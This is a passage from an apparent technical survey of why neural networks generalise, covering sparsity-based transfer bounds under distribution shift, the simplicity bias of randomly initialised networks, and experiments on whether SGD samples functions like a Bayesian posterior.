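The result is strong because the term from the first step grows only logarithmically with the number of features. If 10 features out of a million matter, the search contributes 10 × ln(10^6), or about 138, to the complexity term d + k log n. If the rule is a linear threshold on those 10 features, d is 11 and the total is about 149, whereas a linear classifier that can use all million features has VC dimension 1,000,001. Another million irrelevant features would add only about 7 to the total.

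Exact agreement on the relevant features is a lot to ask, so a second version of the theorem uses the weight ratio, a measure that Aaronson and colleagues take from earlier work on domain adaptation. With p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities in use, it is

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of p(E)/q(E) over all events E with q(E) ≥ ε.

A low ratio means that something common in use was rare in training. If 10 per cent of the mangoes were soft in spring and 80 per cent are soft in August, and nothing else about them has changed, the ratio is 1/8. When the ratio on the relevant features is at least r, the theorem still holds with rε in place of ε in the sample size, because a disagreement with probability ε in use must have had probability at least rε in training, where enough examples would have exposed it. With r = 1/8, the shopper needs somewhat more than eight times as many mangoes.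 If soft mangoes never appeared in spring, r is zero and no number of mangoes is enough.

### Why the true rule's features are not enough

The guarantee requires the features in Feat(h) to keep their distribution, including any that the learned function h uses but the true rule does not. In the red-pixel case, the new photographs can show the same mix of cats and dogs as before, so the features in the true rule keep their distribution, yet x XOR y is wrong on every new photograph. The guarantee does not apply to x XOR y because Feat(h) then includes the pixel, whose distribution has changed. It still applies to x, even though the two functions perform identically on the training data.

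The theorem requires the joint distribution to match, so matching each feature separately is not enough. Suppose the stall in August has the same mix of mangoes as in spring and the same share of blue stickers, but the stickers are now on the bad fruit. Each feature alone has its old distribution, yet a shopper who learned to follow the sticker will buy bad mangoes. The theorem excludes this case, which is a correlation shift, because the joint distribution has changed.

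### Subspace juntas

Whether a rule is sparse depends on the choice of coordinates. A rule that compares the average brightness of an image's two halves uses one feature if the difference in brightness is itself a feature, but uses every pixel if the features are pixels. Goodman raised the same difficulty about the choice of basic words with his "grue" example.

Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to subspace juntas, functions of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix that reduces the n inputs to k weighted sums. The first layer of a neural network computes such sums. The two distributions must now match, or overlap enough, on the subspace that the weighted sums in the true and learned rules together span.

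This generality costs a good deal. Limiting the complexity of g is no longer enough. If g is a single fixed square wave, which alternates between 0 and 1 along a line, merely changing the direction of that line gives a class of infinite VC dimension. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by building g from t polynomial thresholds of degree at most ℓ, a form that covers classifiers with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Their bound on the VC dimension is

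2 × (kn + t × C(k+ℓ, ℓ)) × log(12t(ℓ+1)),

where C(k+ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items from k + ℓ. The term k log n has become kn. For 10 directions in a space of a million inputs, that is ten million instead of 138. Aaronson and colleagues show that the linear growth in n is unavoidable, since even k = 1 includes all linear classifiers through the origin, which have VC dimension n. The subspace version describes which shifts are harmless, but it does not explain how a large network could learn from so few examples.

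### From California to Texas

To see whether sparsity helps on real data, Aaronson and colleagues predicted from 2024 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained on 81,451 people in California and tested on 58,797 in Texas. The model was logistic regression on 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features normally used for this task. They penalised the size of the coefficients, trying 17 penalty strengths. Depending on its strength, the penalty set anywhere from almost none to most of the coefficients to zero. The accuracies below give equal weight to high and low earners and are averages over five random splits of the Californian data.

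| Columns in use | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The Californian results alone give no reason to prefer 102 columns to 702, but the model with 102 does 9.5 points better in Texas. The drop in Texas begins at about the point where the model starts using columns whose distributions differ more between the states. However, the sparsest models are not the best, and some of the shift comes from the encoding. The researchers set columns for categories found only in California to zero for every Texan, so any weight on those columns was useless there. They describe the result as an association because they compared the columns one at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions.

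The census task also has no perfect rule. For such cases, Aaronson and colleagues prove that the error in use is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training-distribution error in the class and λ is the joint error from the older bound. If the best rule errs on 12 per cent of people in training and 13 per cent in use, roughly the rates in the census task, the bound is 37 per cent plus ε even when the relevant features match exactly.

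### Does SGD find sparse functions?

The theorem applies to a learner that returns a sparse function, but it does not show that SGD is such a learner. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms for finding the relevant subspace as an open problem. Results on small networks are mixed.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied inputs that never vary in training. They coded each binary input as +1 or −1, so that x XOR y becomes the product xy, and any function is a weighted sum of such products. If y is always +1 in training, x and xy fit the training data equally well. For networks in which only the last layer learns, they proved that as the network and the number of inputs grow, training approaches the solution with the least weight on long products, which in this example is x. In experiments, small transformers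 came very close to the same kind of solution. For two kinds of linear network, they proved that the weight on the input that never varies shrinks towards zero as the initial parameters get smaller.

Abbe and colleagues' criterion, which favours short products, selects the right function in the red-pixel case, but it doesn't always select the function that uses the fewest features. If two inputs are always equal in training and the correct output is twice the first, the criterion selects the sum of the two, because it minimises squared coefficients and 1² + 1² is less than 2². A network that learns this sum takes half its output from the second input, so it will be wrong if the two inputs differ in new data.

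If the frozen input is coded as 0 rather than 1, its first-layer weights get no training signal and keep their random starting values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that when the data leave enough directions unused, small changes along those directions can flip the output of a trained two-layer network. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights reduced the effect. Changing a single unused pixel would do little harm, since each starting weight is small.

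*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct support for sparsity. In its setting, one feature separates the classes with a linear boundary, and any number of others separate them only with a more complicated one. The paper proves that a very wide network with one hidden layer, if its training converges, ends up using only the first feature, so it is as sparse as possible. But training selects that feature because its boundary is linear, which does not guarantee that the feature will have the same distribution in new data.

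### Bounding the error of one trained network

Applying the theorem also requires knowing which features the network relies on, which is rarely clear for a deep network. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid this requirement by using unlabelled data from the new setting. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on the source data and disagree with it on the target data as much as possible. The bound on the target error is the source error plus the rate of disagreement on the target minus the rate on the source, with a correction for sample size.

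The critic has to be simple, typically a linear function of the network's features or outputs. In the red-pixel case, with equal numbers of cats and dogs, a critic that is linear in x and y cannot compute XOR. At worst it can agree with x on all the old images and disagree on half the new ones, so the error bound is 50 per cent rather than 100. The method assumes that the classifier does no worse against the true labels than against the best critic, which is again an assumption about simplicity.

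Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images. The bound held in 98.9 per cent of cases, whereas four earlier methods underestimated the error at least 70 per cent of the time. The bound was also looser, missing the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the others. For networks trained to make source and target look alike, it held in only 75 per cent of cases. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the critic's training falls short of the greatest possible disagreement, the bound looks tighter but may be false.

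### Relations that hold in every environment

Another approach adds training environments instead of assuming sparsity. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes learning a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Suppose the shopper has records from two markets, and the blue sticker marks a good mango 90 per cent of the time in one and 30 per cent in the other. The best way to use the sticker differs between the markets, so a representation consisting of the sticker does not meet this condition, while one consisting of colour and softness does.

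Sparsity would not have helped here, since the sticker is a single feature. It does help in the red-pixel case, where IRM does not. If the pixel is red in every training environment, x and x XOR y both predict perfectly in all of them, so IRM gives no reason to choose x.

The method therefore depends on which environments the training data happen to include. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that a learner has only finite samples from a small subset of the environments where the relation is supposed to hold. In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) modelled the problem as a game in which an adversary repeatedly presents new combinations of the training groups, including some that go beyond ordinary mixtures. They proved that ordinary training, or a version with added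 noise, has the best possible worst-case guarantee in this game. The result is consistent with the benchmark finding that IRM and related methods do not consistently beat ordinary training, but the proof covers only shifts that reweight groups already present in the data.

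## Why randomly drawn networks favour simple functions

The transfer theorem for sparse functions does not explain why a network would learn a sparse function rather than one of the many others that fit the training data. The prior may be part of the reason, because some functions turn up far more often than others among randomly drawn networks, and the common ones tend to be simple.

### The parameter-function map

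*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes. One can estimate the prior P(f) by drawing parameters at random many times and taking the share of draws that give f.

They did this for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. They recorded each function as the string of its 128 outputs. The network can produce almost all of the 2^128 possible strings. If they were all equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions. In a sample of that size, however, the frequencies varied by as many orders of magnitude as the sample could show. They closely followed Zipf's law, by which the r-th most common function has probability

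P(r) = 1 / (r × ln(2^128)).

The most common function therefore accounts for about 1.1 per cent of all draws. If the law holds down to the rarest functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can confirm at most ten of these, so the rest is extrapolation. The results changed very little with the width of the parameter distribution or with whether it was Gaussian or uniform.

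### The probability-complexity bound

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the function's table. A function that always returns 0 has a very short program, while most functions of seven inputs need about 128 bits because nothing shorter than the table describes them. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate complexity to probability with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of input-output maps:

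P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The bound uses an idea from coding theory. One can assign each function f a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so more probable functions get shorter code words. A short program can compute this code from the network's architecture. The code word and the program together describe f, so K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) + c, where c is roughly the length of the program. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

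With a = 1, the upper bound on the probability of a function with 20 bits of complexity is 2^40 times higher than the bound for one with 60 bits. If both probabilities are close to their bounds, the simpler function is about a trillion times more likely.

Under the bound, complex functions cannot be common, but simple functions can still be rare. The bound also does not prove that a network is biased, since a network that gave every function the same probability of 2^(−128) would satisfy it. The evidence for the bias comes from the sampling experiments.

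No algorithm can compute K for every function, so the experiments use substitutes. The main one is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the new phrases that appear when reading the output string from left to right, so it is low for repetitive strings. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, and with measures of how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. Valle Pérez and colleagues then drew random four-layer convolutional networks and recorded the labels they gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured complexity by how often a boundary between two labels lies close to an image, and again found that simpler labellings were more likely.

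### How many bits must flip

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a version of the bias for very wide ReLU networks that sort strings of n bits into two classes. They measured simplicity by how much of the input has to change before the answer does. For any given string, the nearest string with a different answer is on average at least

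√(n / (2π ln n))

bits away when n is large. If one flips bits in random order instead, the average number of flips before the answer changes grows in proportion to n, and in simulations it was about n/3. For a classifier picked uniformly from all possible ones, the two averages are 1 and 2. For a random network with n = 10,000, they are about 13 and 3,300.

A rough argument explains the second result. The network's answer is the sign of a single output number. One flip changes this number by only about 2/√n of its typical size. Successive random flips move it up or down as in a random walk, so after h flips it has moved by about 2√(h/n) of its typical size. After about n/4 flips, the movement is as large as the number's typical size and is therefore likely to change its sign.

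Resistance to bit flips is a stricter condition than having a short program. The parity function, which returns 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd, takes one line of code, but flipping any one bit changes its answer. De Palma and colleagues' result implies that a random network computes parity with a probability exponentially small in n. Random networks therefore favour functions whose answers rarely change between neighbouring inputs, and many functions with short programs lack this property.

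### Changing the prior to test its effect

To test whether the bias towards simple functions in random networks causes good generalisation, one has to change the prior and see whether generalisation changes too. Mingard and colleagues did this in networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution of width σw. Small weights put such a network in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer, while large weights put it in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow. Raising σw from 1 to 8 weakens the bias in a ten-layer tanh network but has hardly any effect in a ReLU network.

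They first estimated the prior from 100 million draws at each setting. They estimated that even at σw = 8, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times likelier than the average function. This bias is not enough to make random draws favour simple functions overall, because there are so few of them. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. This is close to what they found at σw = 1. If P(f) instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 are together 2^16, or about 65,000, times likelier than functions of complexity 20.

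The next step was the likelihood. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly chosen training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, its chance of fitting 64 examples is about 1 in 850. At each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues took the five functions with the fewest errors and averaged this probability over them. Multiplying by the prior gives a prediction of how complex the learned function will be:

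P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

The prior P(K) depends only on the network, and the average depends only on the data.

They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on different training sets, using a variant of SGD, and measured the complexity of the functions the networks learned. The prediction reproduced the main features of the results for simple and complicated targets, training sets of different sizes, and both values of σw. It hardly changed when they averaged over one function or fifty at each level instead of five.

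The weaker bias harmed generalisation when the target function was fairly simple. After training to zero error on 64 of the 128 rows, networks with σw = 8 made significantly more errors on the other 64 than networks with σw = 1. The σw = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σw = 1 networks most often learned simpler ones. When the target was very complex, both generalised poorly.

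One weakness of the design is that σw also determines where training starts, so it could affect generalisation independently of the prior. The prediction partly addresses this, because it uses σw only through the prior and still matches the trained networks. Whether SGD follows the prior this closely in larger networks needs separate evidence.

On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, larger σw and more layers also led to more errors on new images. The likelihood cannot feasibly be computed for networks of this size, so the argument relies on the resemblance between these results and those from the small case. Mingard and colleagues propose that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, but leave open why one good network does a few points better than another.

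### The bias depends on the architecture

The difference between tanh and ReLU is part of a wider pattern. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) ran random networks of many designs on a grid of inputs. They measured each function's complexity by how quickly its output varies across the grid, the order of the polynomials needed to build that output, and how well it compresses.

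ReLU networks gave simple functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard size, removed the effect of large weights. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity. Network width made no difference to complexity.

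They also built a network out of sine waves with no preference for low frequencies over high ones. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is practically useless because nothing steers it towards one level of complexity. So neither flexibility nor gradient descent is enough to produce generalisation.

Some components of transformers favour simple functions, and others favour complex ones. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from the language model GPT-2, using random weights instead of trained ones. The sequences were fairly compressible. They became simpler with ReLU units and more complex with tanh or sine units, much as in the smaller networks.

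A preference for simple functions can also be a handicap. In one task, networks had to add up several whole numbers, divide by M, and decide whether the remainder was at most M/2. The right answer alternates faster as M gets smaller. ReLU networks solved the version with the largest M, but on the others they fitted every training example and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved every version once the researchers had tuned them to prefer more complex functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) later learned the activation function from the task itself. For image classification, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and its smoother relative GELU. For several other tasks, the method found activation functions that performed better and gave networks a prior favouring more complex functions.

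It is also unclear whether the bias extends to networks that can run any program. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. The smallest total weight with which such a network can compute a complex function f is proportional to K(f)/log₂ K(f). Training that found the best trade-off between fitting the data and keeping weights small would therefore favour short programs. This argument does not carry over to random draws, because as the network grows, independently drawn weights give either almost no networks with small total weight or almost only networks that never produce any output. In the first case, Musat leaves open whether the draws might still favour short programs in some other way.

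### Simple in which language?

A preference for simple functions explains a network's success only if the right function is simple by the same measure. Such measures depend on the language of description, as Goodman showed with "grue". Lempel-Ziv complexity, for instance, depends on the order of the table's 128 rows. Scrambling the rows makes many repetitive tables irregular without changing the functions they represent.

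Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where counting returns to 0 after 18. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function x fits and predicts f(0) = 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits and predicts f(0) = 9. Under classical theory, the learner should choose from a small class of functions, and x belongs to the class a₁x + a₀, which has 19² = 361 members. The other function belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members, so the theory gives no formal reason to prefer either class. Past experience cannot supply a reason either, because learning from old problems which functions to expect in new ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

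A common defence is the invariance theorem, which says that switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that for any particular object, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference arbitrarily large. For a table of 128 bits, a constant of 100 bits would be enough to reverse the ranking of functions. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that gives shorter programs exponentially more weight, and Mingard and colleagues had suggested that it might help explain deep networks. Sterkenburg accepts that the match between a network's prior and a popular compression algorithm may be significant, but sees little point in treating this prior as a proxy for a universal one. The network's prior is one particular bias, and researchers still have to find out which data it suits.

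The experiments are still informative despite this objection. They would be circular if "simple" just meant "likely under the network", but Lempel-Ziv complexity and the size of a Boolean expression are defined without reference to networks, so they could have disagreed with the prior.

One theorem does connect the prior to generalisation. Let P(U) be the probability that a random network fits all m training examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a result from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of learners that pick functions at random. If the learner draws from the posterior, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error rate ε satisfies

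−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

If one random network in 2^1000 fits 10,000 examples, the error rate is at most about 7 per cent with δ = 0.05. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when the target is simple, a random network's chance of fitting the data need not be negligible. But simplicity does not appear in the formula, and the bound is good whenever the prior gives the training labels a high probability, whatever the reason. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this point about related bounds, which imply generalisation only under an assumption about the learning problem. The theorem also covers only new examples from the training distribution.

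The usual reply to the objection is that real data are structured, and Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the functions behind real problems to have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several forms of this reply. They find the claim that the world as a whole is simple too sweeping, and it cannot explain the success of machine learning if that success is also the evidence for it. One narrower claim is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Another is that particular kinds of data, such as photographs, have statistical regularities that suit deep networks. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues suggest that networks may suit real data because researchers kept the components that worked on such data.

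Ebtekar and colleagues favour programs that are short for someone who can already use all the information at hand, rather than programs that are short by an absolute standard. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title to describe it. The researchers prove that another method can predict better than an ideal learner with this preference only to the extent that the method's code already contains information about the data. However, the ideal learner is not computable, so the result does not show that any actual network has the right bias.

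The narrower replies are more convincing because researchers can test them on individual tasks, as they did in the work on learned activation functions. But each test supports the match between bias and data only for the kind of data tested, while OOD generalisation concerns performance on other kinds.

### Unseen inputs of a different kind

The prior assigns probabilities to whole functions, so it also affects predictions on inputs unlike any in the training set. In the earlier example, the seventh input is 0 in all 64 training rows and 1 in all 64 later rows. In Mingard and colleagues' approximation, a function that is wrong on half of all rows has a probability of only 2^(−64) of fitting 64 randomly chosen rows. But if all its errors are on rows where the seventh input is 1, it is certain to fit this training set, and only the prior can make it less probable than other functions that fit.

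How much the prior helps depends on how complex the alternative function is. One alternative to a function that ignores the seventh input agrees with it on the old rows but gives 64 arbitrary outputs on the new ones. Those outputs take about 64 extra bits to describe, so with a = 1 the ceiling on the alternative's probability is 2^64 times lower. Another alternative reverses every answer when the seventh input is 1, which takes only a few extra bits to describe. If it takes five, the ceiling is only 32 times lower. The bound is therefore strong evidence that a network will not behave haphazardly on new kinds of input, but only weak evidence against its following a simple wrong rule.

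In the red-pixel example, resistance to flips offers some further protection. De Palma and colleagues' formula for the correlation between outputs implies that flipping one particular bit out of 10,000 changes a random network's answer with a probability of at most about 0.6 per cent. This figure may not hold after training, because a network that has fitted thousands of photographs is no longer a typical random network. Resistance to flips also helps little with large shifts. Turning a photograph into a sketch changes most of the pixels at once, and flipping about a third of the bits, even at random, is enough to change the answer.

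The measurements on images are similarly limited, because Valle Pérez and colleagues recorded only how random networks labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A labelling that is simple on those images could be complicated on sketches of the same objects. A preference for simplicity can also select the wrong feature. When Teney, Hartmann and colleagues trained networks on digits beside a coloured band that also predicted the label, the networks with the strongest bias towards simple functions relied on the colour.

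## Whether training behaves like drawing from the posterior

The prior describes networks with random parameters, but SGD chooses the parameters of a trained network, and it could reach some functions far more or less often than their share of parameter space implies. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, measured how often SGD arrives at particular functions and found that the frequencies roughly match the posterior probabilities. If that holds generally, a network's architecture explains most of its ability to generalise, and SGD is mainly a fast way to find a typical solution.

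### Counting the functions that SGD finds

The claim concerns two probabilities. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random parameters and stopping once the network fits the training set S, ends at the function f. P_B(f | S) is the posterior probability of f, meaning the chance that a random network computes f, given that it fits S. The claim is that

P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S).

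Nobody can compare two networks on every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues used a fixed set of test images, usually 100, and counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave all these images the same labels. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd from even digits using 10,000 MNIST images. Each test image has two possible labels, so 2^100 functions, or about 10^30, fit the training data.

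To estimate P_SGD, they trained a million networks from different random starting points and counted how often each pattern of 100 labels came up. They used a Gaussian process to estimate P_B, because drawing random networks and keeping only those that fit 10,000 digits would leave practically none. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and for squared-error loss the posterior has a formula. They drew a million samples from this posterior and turned each into 100 labels.

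The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability in both the SGD and posterior samples. Each function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability, although the average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10^(−30). The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior.

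The match is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that some test images are much harder than others, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a whole pattern of labels is therefore close to the product of 100 separate probabilities, one for each image. So training and posterior sampling will agree on the probabilities of functions whenever each image is about equally hard for both.

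The researchers found similar correlations for several variants of SGD, for convolutional networks that classified pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network that classified film reviews by processing them word by word. The match was less close with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, possibly because calculating the posterior then required a further approximation.

### Where the match breaks down

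Mingard and colleagues explain the match with an informal argument about the loss landscape. A function that occupies a large volume of parameter space probably has a large basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. SGD may have other biases, but if volumes differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, those biases will rarely change which functions it finds most often.

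By this argument, the match should weaken when the volumes are less unequal. To test this, the researchers gave 20 per cent of the training digits random labels, which flattens the posterior. The average error was then 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the posterior. Functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.3 per cent of the posterior's probability but only 24.3 per cent of the optimiser's. Training still found the functions with a high posterior probability, but most of the time it found others. The match was also weaker with 1,000 training examples than with 20,000.

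The optimiser's settings affect the error even with clean labels. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 more than doubled the error, from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair on a scale of 10^30 functions, but they matter to someone who has to use the network.

A more basic objection is that the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) therefore reject the result for practical networks. The approximation is reasonable for layers of 1,024 units, but the objection is a good reason to sample finite networks directly.

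### Guess and check

The volume hypothesis, a similar claim about finite networks, is that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. The most direct test is "guess and check", which draws all the parameters at random, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise draws again. The networks it keeps are exact samples from the posterior.

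Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after learning from 2 to 32 examples. The network could fit its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images did not guarantee that the random solutions would generalise.

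The comparison depended on how they grouped the networks. They rescaled each network's weights, calculated its training loss, and compared only networks with similar losses. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD "would perform much much better" without this grouping, because most random solutions have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the result to the starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When each weight started at a random value between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With the smaller starting weights that are standard, SGD's average rose to 96.3 per cent.

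Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number leaves its classifications unchanged. SGD is sensitive to the scale because large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already low by the time the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients are then tiny, and learning practically stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the training images. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks that guess and check had found, and almost all of them improved. Solutions as good as SGD's must therefore be a small part of the volume that fits 16 images.

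Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed that of guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check and either lowered SGD's or left it about the same, which suggests that the harm from depth comes from the architecture.

These experiments have to be small. A function that picks between two labels at random has one chance in 2^32, or about one in four billion, of labelling 32 examples correctly. With ten classes and 30 examples, the chance is one in 10^30.

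### Estimating volume on larger tasks

Physicists have methods for estimating the volume of regions too small to find by random sampling. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one to a small network that separates two interlocking spirals of points. Most of the parameter settings that fit the training data, measured by volume, had very high test accuracy.

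Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to house prices, small image datasets and polymer properties. They treated a network's parameters as the positions of atoms and its loss as their energy, so that they could explore the parameter space with a molecular dynamics simulation. Entropy here is the logarithm of volume in parameter space. At a given low training loss, the highest-entropy states usually did better on test data than networks trained with SGD, and otherwise did about as well.

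This appears to contradict what Peleg and Hein found, but the two studies used very different networks. Part of the disagreement may come from Yang and colleagues' use of narrow networks, on which SGD does relatively poorly. Their MNIST network had only 362 parameters. When they widened the layers of a network on a spiral task from 30 units to 1,000, the advantage of the high-entropy states disappeared, and it also shrank with width on other tasks. Consistent with this, Peleg and Hein found that wider layers helped SGD and did little for random solutions.

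### Thirty, three hundred and six hundred examples

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko propose a different way to reconcile these results. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, while most of Yang and colleagues' experiments used hundreds or thousands. Pakman and his co-authors therefore measured how the gap between random solutions and trained networks changes with training set size.

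In the networks studied, every weight is either −1 or 1. The base network has one convolutional layer, two further layers and 75,958 weights in total, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. The Wang-Landau method uses a random walk through these networks to estimate g(A, Q), the number of them with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q.
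2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and measure the new network's two accuracies.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), using the current estimates. The walk always accepts a move to a combination that seems rarer, and often refuses a move to one that seems more common.
4. Multiply the estimate for the walk's current combination by a factor, initially e ≈ 2.718. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
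5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue from step 2. Stop when the factor is almost exactly 1.

At first, the walk visits common combinations more often, so their estimates rise until it no longer visits them more than others. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. To save time, the researchers covered only a limited range of accuracies and split it among four or six walks that occasionally exchanged networks. Even so, each run with 300 or 600 examples took between 11 and 27 days.

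Among networks that fit every training example, the estimated number of networks peaks sharply at one test accuracy. A random solution would almost certainly land close to this peak, so guess and check would reach about this accuracy if it were feasible. The table compares this accuracy with that of networks trained by a version of gradient descent for binary weights, using either all the examples at every step or small batches (SGD).

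| Data | Training images | Random solutions | Gradient descent, all examples | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

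On MNIST, gradient descent's lead over random solutions fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. The researchers also tested a deeper and a wider network. From 30 to 300 examples, the lead shrank in all 12 combinations of network, dataset and training method. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four. With 600 examples, training still led by at least 5.4 points in every combination.

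The percentage-point gap between two accuracies tends to shrink as both approach 100%, so error rates are worth checking too. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. By this measure, the evidence that the optimiser matters less with more data is mixed.

The size of the training set cannot explain everything either. Yang and colleagues found that high-entropy states clearly outperformed SGD on a spiral task with only 40 training points, hardly more than Peleg and Hein's 32 images. But each point has just two coordinates, so 40 points may determine the pattern far better than 32 images determine what a digit looks like. The outcome probably depends on the number of examples relative to the difficulty of the task, and on the width of the network.

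### Why more data makes random solutions better

Part of the trend follows from how quickly training data rule out bad functions. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs is about 1,900 times more likely to fit 30 random examples than one that is wrong on 30 per cent ((0.9/0.7)^30). If the worse functions fill a million times more of the parameter space, they will still make up most of the solutions. With 600 examples the factor is about 10^65, so the worse functions will almost certainly no longer be the majority.

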